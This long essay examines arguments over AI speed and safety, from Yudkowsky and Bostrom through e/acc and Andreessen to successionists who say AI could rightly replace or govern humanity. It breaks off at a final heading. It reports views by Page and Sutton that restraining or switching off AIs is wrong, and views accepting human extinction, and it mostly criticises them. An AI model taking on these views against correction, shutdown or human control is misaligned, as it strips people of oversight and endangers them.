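When he reexamined his 1997 design, he decided that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools such as computers with no programs to run.

A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind works by maximising a fixed utility function, and Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't. This limits the argument to showing that intelligence does not guarantee good values, because someone could build a very capable AI with bad ones. How likely developers are to build such an AI depends on their methods.

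In late 2002 Yudkowsky concluded that he had to stop. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe. He had previously compared his project with its rivals, but he realised that being the best available team would not help if their AI still killed everyone.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that this strategy was itself risky. He expected making AI friendly to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that put safety first would probably lose the race. Another commenter answered that there was no point in building AGI sooner without knowing the outcome would be good. Two years later Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

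Yudkowsky wrote these accounts about six years after the last of the events, and he admits he is unsure of the order of events. But his earlier writing is consistent with the accounts. In the April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, but he no longer assumed that people would recognise its ethics as kindness.

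Eliezer Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence after he stopped trying to hasten it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a beneficial superintelligence that sets the world up to run by better rules and then fades into the background. The institute he co-founded took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, worked for years on the mathematics of alignment, and now calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

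Speed therefore seems to have been a means to an end for Yudkowsky, since he gave it up once he no longer believed it would lead to a good future. He first began to doubt it because of what he felt he owed a supporter, and no bribe or threat was involved in his change of mind. Still, it took him about six years to see a problem he later called obvious, so an instrumental belief can be nearly as hard to give up as a sacred one. Garfinkel also thinks less changed than it might seem, because in his view Yudkowsky was as overconfident about doom from nanotechnology in 1999 as he later was about doom from AI.

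### What a delay costs

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom belonged to the same circle, and he and More were two of the 22 people who wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom hopes that the "responsible use" of technology will eventually make people posthuman, with far greater capacities than they have now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he tries to work out how much speed and safety are each worth to someone with this kind of hope.

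Bostrom starts with the case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has around 10¹³ stars, and nearly all of their energy is going to waste. If each star supported 10 billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at any one time. Bostrom estimates that about 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for every second that settling it is delayed. If future people were computer simulations, which need much less energy, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

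Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, should put safety ahead of developing technology at top speed. The stars will burn for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a minute fraction of the happiness possible, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

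Suppose that space stays usable for *T* years, that each year is equally valuable, and that humanity's chance of surviving to use it is *p* after the risk is reduced by one percentage point. On average, the reduction gains 0.01*T* years' worth of value, and a delay of *d* years loses *pd* years' worth. If *T* is a billion, the gain is 10 million years' worth. Since *p* cannot be more than 1, the gain outweighs the loss from any delay shorter than 10 million years.

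But the same view of the future can also support haste. Bostrom's calculation supports a delay if it makes humanity safer overall, and in 2000 Yudkowsky thought that delay would make humanity less safe. Bostrom also saw merit in this argument. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a 2002 passage in which he describes superintelligence as especially worth promoting because it could reduce many other threats.

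Two people who value the future identically can want opposite policies on AI if they estimate the risks differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI built today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and that ten years of safety research would halve that risk. If other dangers have a 0.5% chance of causing extinction each year, waiting raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to about 86%. If they have a 2% chance each year, waiting lowers it from 80% to about 74%. Either person could change sides after seeing new evidence about the risks.

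The acceptable delay also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom reached 10 million years by counting people who will exist only if humanity survives. Someone who cares only about people already alive should accept much less delay. About 6 billion people were alive in 2000, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would have saved 60 million of them on average. At Yudkowsky's rate of 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would have died during a year's delay. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a one-point cut in risk would have justified a delay of only about 13 months. Bostrom accepted that people with this narrower concern should care about speed as well as safety.

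### From the mailing list to the AI companies

Some of the institute's donors also funded the companies that now compete to build AGI. The investor Peter Thiel gave to the Singularity Institute and backed DeepMind early. OpenAI named him among its funders when it launched in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave to MIRI and invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 Anthropic announced that he had led its first major funding round.

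In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that the institute should have as much money as it did. Five years later, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he led, gave OpenAI $30 million, and he joined OpenAI's board.

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic of his company, so he may have exaggerated. If he was even partly right, warnings about superintelligence helped start the AI race, which Yudkowsky now wants to end.

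These links show that people could fear AI and still fund it, but they don't prove that the donors and founders shared a creed, since investors back companies for many reasons.

### One ideology or several?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism share a creed, which they call TESCREAL after the movements' initials. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe, and Rationalists are a community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people in the distant future. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and inspired the race to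 build AGI. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini summarise the charge as being that TESCREAL is a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics.

The common ancestry is fairly easy to document because the same few people keep appearing in the early texts. The two sides' hopes also overlap. In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres points out that longtermists and effective accelerationists both want civilisation to expand into space and would both accept non-biological successors. Torres therefore calls their quarrel a "family dispute", mainly over how likely AGI is to destroy everything. Yudkowsky's life is good evidence for this reading, since changing his mind about that one question was enough to move him from one side to the other.

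Critics reply that the label lumps together people who want different things. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing from the left in 2023, objected that it ignores a long tradition of socialist and social-democratic transhumanists. Torres acknowledges that effective altruists originally worked only on global poverty, which has no obvious connection to settling the galaxy. People grouped under the label also differ in outlook. Torres reports that Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, justifies growth by appealing to the "will of the universe", whereas More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, insisted that extropy was only a metaphor, not a real force.

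The charge of authoritarianism fits some of these people better than others. Max More wanted people to modify themselves voluntarily and rejected compulsion, including by experts. Yudkowsky's plan from 2000 is more troubling, because a handful of programmers would have transformed everyone's lives while evading any law the public passed to stop them.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, concedes that a major dispute divides the bundle. Some members want to become posthuman themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers, and strongly object to letting separately built AIs displace humanity. Torres nevertheless calls both camps "pro-extinctionist", on the grounds that posthumans would have no use for ordinary people and would not keep them around for long. This might well happen, but it is a forecast, and someone who wants posthumans and ordinary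 people to live side by side can reject it without wanting anybody to die out.

The label "transhumanist" also does not predict who would accept slower AI development, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone trying to negotiate over AI. Yudkowsky fits the label about as well today as he did in 1996, though he no longer wants to speed AI up.

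## The accelerationist argument that slowing AI is a moral crime

Accelerationists still make the argument for haste that Yudkowsky gave up, which is that people die every day because we don't yet have superintelligence. Some also argue from physics that the universe favours the growth of intelligence. The two arguments often appear together but can lead to different policies. Someone who wants AI for its cures should accept a delay that prevents more deaths than it causes, but wanting intelligence to fill the galaxy gives no such reason to count lives on Earth.

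### How e/acc began

Guillaume Verdon launched effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The name is a play on effective altruism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes his May 2022 tweet describing e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, a user called Swarthy published the first newsletter on the idea on 31 May. Verdon and another pseudonymous writer, Bayeslord, published a list of its tenets on 10 July.

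In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed on diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon said his ideas had pulled him out of a "nihilistic rabbit hole", in which the eventual heat death of the universe seemed to make everything pointless. He and his friends had bonded by mocking effective altruists, AI safety researchers and others who "seek to control our lives". So the movement gave its founders a sense of meaning as well as a position on technology.

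*The No-Human Future* (2026) explains that the word "accelerationism" is also used for extremists who want to bring down society and build a white ethnostate. E/acc owes more to the British philosopher Nick Land, whom Verdon and Bayeslord credit with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

### The physics e/acc borrows

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Verdon and Bayeslord start from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how life might have emerged. Living things take in free energy (energy that can do work) and give off waste heat. This increases the world's entropy, roughly its disorder, even while the organism stays orderly. Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They see evolution, intelligence, companies and capitalism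 as successively larger examples of this process, which e/acc aims to speed up.

They derive this from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that runs several separate results together. The exponential comes from Gavin Crooks's theorem, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

*P*(forward) / *P*(backward) = *e*^(Δ*S*/*k*)

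Here Δ*S* is the entropy that the process produces and *k* is a constant of nature. If Δ*S* is 10*k*, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. Breaking an egg produces far more entropy than that, which is why eggs never unbreak.

But the theorem doesn't rank futures by how much entropy they produce. England's theory does compare outcomes, but entropy is only one factor. Another is how easily matter can reach each outcome. For example, a diamond would produce entropy by turning into graphite, but at room temperature the change is far too slow to see. Torres, in Truthdig, calls England's theory highly speculative and points out that England never extended it to economics.

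Verdon and Bayeslord also draw on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which implies, roughly, that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. They infer that societies should let many technologies compete and that regulation does harm by reducing variety. This is a reasonable argument about most products, since regulators often can't predict what will work. However, selection improves a population by letting the failures die while the rest carry on, which can't happen if one failed experiment kills everybody.

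### From "the universe tends to" to "we ought to"

Even if the physics were right, it would not establish what anyone should do. Verdon and Bayeslord say that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". A reader replied under their post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. An accelerationist could answer that curing her preserves an intelligent being, but this answer relies on the value of intelligence, not on thermodynamics.

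Verdon and Bayeslord seem to rely on that value as well. If producing entropy were the goal, the Sun would serve it better than any civilisation, since it gives out about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. Early in their notes they describe life as turning free energy into entropy, but when they discuss the will of the universe, they say life turns free energy into "utility", which is not a physical quantity. By changing the word, they assume the moral premise that the argument was supposed to establish.

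Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* report that supporters tend to answer this objection by saying that anyone who fights the universe will lose. If so, nobody needs to accelerate anything, and regulators are wasting their time but doing no harm. If regulators can slow AI down, its growth isn't inevitable, and accelerationists still need to explain why that growth would be good.

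A more modest version of the reply is that countries that restrain AI will fall behind those that don't. This is a sensible claim about competition, but it gives no reason to reject a limit that all the leading countries accept.

### No special allegiance to biological life

The notes state that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon and Bayeslord compare a strict attachment to the human form with the old belief that Earth is the centre of the universe. They expect intelligence will have to move into non-biological matter to reach the stars.

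Other accelerationists sound more attached to people. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes an e/acc newsletter that calls human flourishing "one of our core values". It also quotes Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, as saying that more technology means more humans. The article suggests that such statements may be marketing, and contrasts them with Verdon's confirmation in December 2022 that the consciousness e/acc wants to preserve need not be human. The difference could also reflect sincere disagreement, because e/acc is a loose movement that anyone can join by adding the label to their username.

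Verdon does not want AI to kill everyone. A defender commenting on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* points out that Verdon prefers a world with more consciousness, and suggests that people who share his confidence in markets expect them to keep AI aligned. But a world with less consciousness isn't less likely just because it would be worse.

Verdon and Bayeslord argue that AI won't lead to a world of "zombies", intelligent machines with no inner life, because conscious machines would outcompete them. But nobody knows whether consciousness gives a machine any advantage. If unconscious machines could do the same work with less energy, competition would favour them, and e/acc would have helped to extinguish consciousness, which its founders want to spread above all else.

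### Andreessen's argument from lives saved

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a more human-centred case. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he promises every child a tireless AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator, and calls developing AI a "moral obligation". He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive.

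This argument is weak because a machine doesn't need to be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program will steer a game towards checkmate even against a strong opponent. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in his notes on a copy of the essay, also complains that Andreessen calls AI tutors infinitely compassionate but insists that AI is only code when he discusses danger.

Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists. He proposes enforcing existing laws, banning any new harmful uses and building AI for defence, an idea that d/acc takes much further. He expects broader regulation to protect big companies from competition, as he thinks American banking reform did after 2008. His greatest fear is that China will lead the world in AI.

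He put the case more fiercely that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths are "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that people stopped from existing. At the end he lists the manifesto's "patron saints", beginning with the Twitter accounts of Verdon and Bayeslord. Yet his vision differs a good deal from theirs. He writes that "all the machines work for us" and wants a population of 50 billion or more, so his future could not include AI replacing humanity, though Verdon's might.

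### Is it murder to slow AI down?

The charge of murder is most plausible if slowing AI resembles obstructing a rescue. Most people think it is worse to block an ambulance than to fail to call one, and a regulator who stops a laboratory from finding a cure is arguably blocking the ambulance.

Drug trials are a closer comparison. Some patients die waiting for regulators to approve a drug that would have saved them, and economists have long argued that approval is too slow. Still, hardly anyone calls the regulators murderers, because they mean to save lives and untested drugs kill people too. The same reasoning applies to people who want to slow AI because they think it could kill everyone. And if deaths caused by delay count as murder, so should deaths caused by moving too fast, which means the two policies have to be compared by how many people each would kill.

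Accelerationists don't apply the standard consistently either. In his June essay, Andreessen says AI startups should receive no government assistance, though subsidies might well bring cures sooner. If he replied that withholding help is less bad than getting in the way, his argument would rest partly on freedom from interference, not only on the number of lives saved. An article in Mother Jones objects that people could build a better world with existing tools, for instance by reducing deaths among children and mothers. It also quotes a tweet from Verdon's account calling charity "a waste" and recommending investment in startups.

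### How much safety would justify a year's delay?

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. If AI will eventually prevent all these deaths, then about 60 million more people will die if it is postponed by a year. This remains true even if the cures spread slowly, because the delay pushes back every stage of their spread by a year.

A year's delay therefore saves more existing people than it costs if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.73 percentage points. Longer delays need larger reductions, while a less miraculous AI makes delay cheaper:

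| Length of delay | If AI would prevent all deaths | If it would prevent half | If it would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.73 points | 0.37 points | 0.07 points |
| 5 years | 3.7 points | 1.8 points | 0.37 points |
| 10 years | 7.3 points | 3.7 points | 0.73 points |

These figures treat all deaths alike. If AI gave dying people an average of only ten extra years, while extinction took 40 years from everyone, the break-even point for a one-year delay would fall to about 0.18 points. If AI could make old people young again, they would lose as much as anyone by dying early, and the figure would stay near 0.73. The table also ignores future generations, whose interests would favour caution much more strongly, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

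None of this shows that a delay would make AI safer. If developers spent a year's delay building up computing power and learned nothing about alignment, the delay could lead to 60 million deaths with no benefit.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most careful version of the argument from lives saved. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Not building it isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

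In this paper he counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let them live for about 1,400 years by holding their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, doing so gives people a longer expected life than never launching it when

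(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that almost any gamble is worth taking. Someone choosing between launching this year and next year should wait if a year's work would reduce the risk by more than about one percentage point.

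Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait. The risk starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, while people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it. Expected life is longest with a wait of

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

With an initial risk of 20% that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait is only about eight months. But this result depends heavily on *m*₀, the annual death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, which implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, but his model spreads their deaths evenly.

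The first year of waiting cuts the risk from 20% to 18%. That is barely worth it if 2.5% of people die that year, but clearly worth it if 0.73% do. At realistic death rates that account for people now alive getting older, the best wait in this example is roughly ten years.

Bostrom then adds many complications. Caring less about the distant future or being reluctant to gamble with one's life generally lengthens the wait, while the hope of a much better life shortens it. He also finds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. An earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), similarly suggests that selfish people should accept bigger gambles than would be wise for humanity as a whole.

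Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a real AGI to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until AGI exists and then, in many cases, pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conflicts with Andreessen's claim that any deceleration is wrong, because even people who care only about their own survival would often benefit from a well-timed pause.

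The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, found Bostrom's paper shocking. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he objects that it leaves out future generations and doesn't mention consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. But Bostrom presents his conclusions as conditional. Replying to readers of the LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he appears to have written that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people.

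### Three accelerationist replies

Accelerationists can accept the break-even calculation and still oppose delay if they think there is almost no risk to reduce. Truthdig quotes Verdon as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". If the probability is below 0.73%, even eliminating the risk would not justify losing a year of cures. A commenter on *What is up with e/acc* explains that, to many accelerationists, people who want to ban AI look like people who would have banned penicillin. This position is consistent, but it needs good evidence that the risk is so low. Andreessen reasonably asks what observation would prove the pessimists wrong, but he doesn't name one that would prove him wrong.

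Another reply is that a delay never lasts just a year. Andreessen cites nuclear power. President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, and the country never built them. Bostrom also worries that a brief pause could become a permanent ban, in which case everyone now alive would die without the cures. On a simple count of lives, even a 1% chance of this would raise the break-even point by about one percentage point, which is more than the year of delay itself adds. This exaggerates the loss, because a death from old age in 2070 counts the same as a death in a catastrophe next year. Even so, the objection is a good reason to give any pause an expiry date.

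Finally, Andreessen objects that only tyranny could stop AI. He imagines a world government that monitors every computer and sends "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters" to seize processors. Stopping everyone from using AI might require such measures, but slowing frontier development would require much less, because only a few companies can afford the data centres that train the most advanced systems. Bostrom, who also fears a totalitarian outcome, describes a milder arrangement in which the United States and China temporarily suspend large training runs and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. Control would become harder if ordinary computers could one day run dangerous systems.

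### Sacred value or calculation?

Andreessen's language has several marks of a sacred value. He condemns "any" deceleration and calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral". His use of the word "murder" also makes it hard to treat the choice as a tragic trade-off between lives, because most people would refuse to negotiate over how much murder is acceptable.

Most of his reasons are ordinary forecasts, though. He thinks AI will save lives, raise wages and keep America ahead of China, and he could be wrong about any of these. He has also acted more flexibly than he writes. His manifesto lists "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names for a campaign against technology. Yet as Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out, his firm had a written code of ethics and he sat on the board of Meta, which employed many people to work on trust and safety.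 On balance, his claim about speed looks like a weighing of benefits against harms, expressed in absolute language. If he holds anything sacred, it is more likely to be freedom from state control, as with the libertarian students in Tetlock's experiment.

Verdon may be closer to a true believer. He and Bayeslord ask for "faith" in the process of adaptation. That argument doesn't depend on saving lives, so showing that a delay would save any number of them couldn't refute it. But he has also called deceleration "the real killer", which does appeal to the death toll. Neither he nor Andreessen names a level of risk at which he would slow down. Someone with a sacred value would refuse to name one, but so might someone who thinks the risk is too small to discuss.

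Andreessen seems to stand by his position in 2026. On New Year's Day, his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation in which he and his co-founder discuss the essay. The firm has also funded political campaigns against AI regulation. Verdon has put his interest in thermodynamics to more practical use by founding Extropic, which designs AI chips that compute with random thermal fluctuations.

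## Arguments that AI should succeed or govern humanity

Verdon's view that it doesn't matter whether minds are biological is much older than e/acc. Since the 1980s, a few scientists and writers have argued that machines could be humanity's rightful heirs, and some of them would accept human extinction if the heirs were good enough. Others want people to survive but expect AI to end up in charge, often without much enthusiasm.

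### Machines as children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would displace humanity, and he welcomed this. He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who thought that life began with clay crystals that copied themselves, and that DNA helped the crystals before replacing them. Moravec expected machines to replace DNA in the same way. He argued that people already pass on much through culture instead of genes, and that once machines can carry on that culture and improve their own designs, it will no longer need human bodies. He thought of the machines as children because they would inherit what people had learned. In *Robot* (1999), he suggested that they might keep humanity in a comfortable retirement for a while.

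Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Landymore in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The physicist Max Tegmark recounts the exchange in *Life 3.0* (2017). Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone who treats a mind as inferior because it runs on silicon. Page also thought that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win, according to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Musk has since cited the quarrel as a reason for co-founding OpenAI. Tegmark and Musk both disagreed with Page, so he may have put his case more carefully than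 they remember.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks AI will inevitably succeed humanity. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no one can hold everyone back because no one speaks for all of humanity. He expects researchers to eventually understand how intelligence works and to keep going after machines match people. The most intelligent agents would then tend to gain resources and power. But restraining AI doesn't require a world government, because a few countries that control the supply of advanced chips could do a lot by agreement.

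Succession could be inevitable and still be bad, so Sutton also makes a moral case. He compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents have no such button, but they do spend many years shaping a child's character, and the police can still arrest the child as an adult. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". He thought wiping out humanity would be OK if people really were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be, though he did not say that they are.

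Daniel Faggella also sets conditions. His "worthy successor" would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and forms of life, as evolution has. He told the Journal that the "eternal locus of all moral value" would not be opposable thumbs. But he doesn't want companies to race, because an AI built in a hurry might meet neither condition.

### Musk and the biological bootloader

In March 2026, Ginevra Davis's *The Silicon Man*, in Arena Magazine, compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that loads a computer's main software at startup and then has nothing left to do. In this metaphor, people exist to bring superintelligence into the world and then watch what it does. Davis thinks this needn't be a bad role, since people often do the same for other people, as the immigrants who arrived at Ellis Island did. But those immigrants chose to come, and many of them hoped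 their own children would have better lives.

Davis took the bootloader metaphor from Musk, whose tone about it has changed. In 2012 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind pointed out to Musk that a hostile AI could follow human colonists to Mars, which undermined his plan for a refuge there. In 2014 Musk tweeted that he hoped humanity was "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". By April 2025 he was saying that it increasingly appeared to be one, without repeating that hope. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

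Many readers took Musk's October post to mean that machines should replace people. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who found it terrifying that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, also understood Musk to be describing a successor species. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) treated the post as a new version of Musk's old warning and noted that he was still worried about safety.

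An interview broadcast two weeks later supports a milder reading than Marcus's. According to a Chinese version of the conversation in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that people could not keep control of a vastly smarter AI. He expected it to treat them much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. He also said the threat to human survival remained real, and he wanted AI to be curious enough to find human civilisation worth keeping.

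So Musk probably expects people to survive without being in charge, which is closer to handover than to extinction. This is only mildly reassuring, since chimpanzees are endangered. The October post also defines success entirely by how far superintelligence spreads, so humanity could succeed by that measure and still die out.

### The argument for replacement

None of these people has set out a formal argument, but most of them rely on something like this:

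1. A mind's value does not depend on whether the mind is biological.
2. AI could have more of whatever makes minds valuable than humanity has.
3. It can be good to replace something valuable with something more valuable.

It would follow that AI replacing humanity can be good.

Moravec argued that biology isn't essential by imagining a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain, a little at a time, with electronics that do the same job. The patient stays awake and notices no change, so it would be odd if they stopped mattering at some point in the operation. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living cells can answer that the patient's experience would fade while their behaviour stayed the same, and nobody knows how to settle the disagreement.

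Even if Moravec was right, he showed only that a machine would matter if it did everything a brain does. Current AI systems don't copy how a brain works. They learn from human writing, so they could describe feelings fluently whether or not they have any. Consciousness might not require biology, and every AI that anyone builds might still be unconscious.

Suppose AI successors have a probability *c* of being conscious, and would be worth *k* times as much as humanity if they were and nothing if they weren't. Replacing humanity then has a higher expected value than keeping it only if *ck* is greater than 1. If *c* is 5% and *k* is 10, the expected value of replacement is half that of keeping humanity. If *k* is 1,000, it is 50 times as high, but many people would distrust the calculation sooner than accept the same 95% chance that nobody is left to experience anything.

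Successionists might be able to wait rather than gamble. By the reasoning in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, a century's delay loses only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. A century of research on consciousness would justify the delay even if it raised *c* from 50% by only one in 20 million. The research would have to achieve much more if something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime. With a 0.1% risk of that each year, waiting a century would cut the chance of any succession by nearly 10%, and the research would have to raise *c* from 50% to more than 55%. That still seems a reasonable hope for a century of work on a question that successionists think determines the value of the universe.

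### Whether AI would have more value

AIs could surpass people in several ways that philosophers tend to consider morally important. Developers could make billions of copies of a happy mind, run each copy faster than a brain and keep it going for thousands of years. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call minds that gain unusually large benefits from resources "super-beneficiaries".

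But AIs could also be miserable, or indifferent to everything except a trivial goal. Companies choose designs that customers will pay for, and a system can be excellent at writing software without enjoying its existence. Greater intelligence would not by itself give an AI better values, as Yudkowsky realised in 2002. Sutton says people might cease to be the most interesting part of the universe, but he doesn't say whether the more interesting thing would be happy or kind.

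Landymore objects that successionists treat humanity as expendable while giving it a vital cosmic role as a stepping stone. These views don't really conflict, since humanity could matter because of what it leads to. Successionists have more trouble explaining why the universe needs improving at all. One answer is that the AIs would enjoy their lives, but this depends on the AIs being conscious. Another is that intelligence or complexity is valuable even when nobody experiences it, but most people will see no reason to give up their lives for that.

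### From more value to replacement

The largest gap in the argument is the step from having more value to being entitled to take somebody's place. A happy family isn't entitled to evict a lonely homeowner just because they would enjoy the house more. Most people think individuals have rights that hold even when violating them would increase total happiness. Strict utilitarians disagree, but even they usually have practical reasons not to evict people.

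AIs don't need Earth. Less than half a billionth of the Sun's light reaches it, so AIs could leave the whole planet to people and still have nearly all of the Sun's energy. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that if super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and people shared the rest, the result could be close to the best outcome from both points of view. So AI's potential to hold more value is a reason to create AIs alongside people, but gives little reason to get rid of people.

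But this compromise requires someone to enforce it on the AIs, and Page and Sutton both object to controlling AIs. If people can't restrain the AIs, humanity's share depends entirely on the AIs' goodwill.

### Consent and loyalty to humanity

The journalist Garrison Lovely objects to the whole project of replacing people with machines because whoever builds a successor would be deciding for everyone else. "No one voted for this," writes Lovely (2026) in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. A successionist might reply that nobody asked slaveholders for permission before freeing slaves, and that humanity has no right to veto the freedom of other minds. But unlike the slaves, the proposed successors don't exist yet, so deciding not to build them would leave nobody in captivity.

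When Page made the charge of speciesism, he used a word that the philosopher Peter Singer had popularized in arguing against cruelty to animals. Singer thought ignoring a creature's suffering because of its species was as arbitrary as ignoring a person's because of their race. Bernard Williams replied in *The Human Prejudice* (2006) that people judge what matters from a human point of view because the universe has no point of view. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who decide that the world would be better without people. Williams thought it would be fair to ask any humans who sided with the aliens, convinced by their reasoning, which side they were on.

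Loyalty permits parents to feed their own children before a stranger's, but not to kill the stranger's child to help their own. Similarly, loyalty to humanity permits people to decline to build a successor, but it would not excuse mistreating conscious AIs if somebody created them.

Asking how much better an AI would have to be before it could replace people may itself outrage anyone who holds humanity sacred, as with Tetlock's taboo trade-offs. This may explain why readers reacted so angrily to a single sentence from Musk. People who hold humanity sacred refuse to trade it away, however wise or happy a successionist says the successor would be.

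### Transhumanists who want to be the successors

Émile Torres objects that the word "successionism" obscures the fact that some transhumanists want to become the successors themselves. Torres cites Sam Altman as an example. Altman has said that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and he signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for later uploading. Another example is Dario Amodei, who has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he added that this carries risks.

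Torres is right that the label leaves people out. Even Moravec is hard to classify, because he hoped that people would move their own minds into machines as well as build new minds. But the examples support less than Torres claims. A man who arranges to preserve his own brain has not said what should happen to anyone else. Torres also concedes that Amodei would probably never publicly say that biological humans should die out.

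The two groups also want different things from AI developers. People who hope a superintelligence will upload their minds and look after them for a million years need alignment to work, so they have a strong selfish reason to support safety research. People who object to alignment on principle don't have that reason.

### Does successionism spread because it eases fear?

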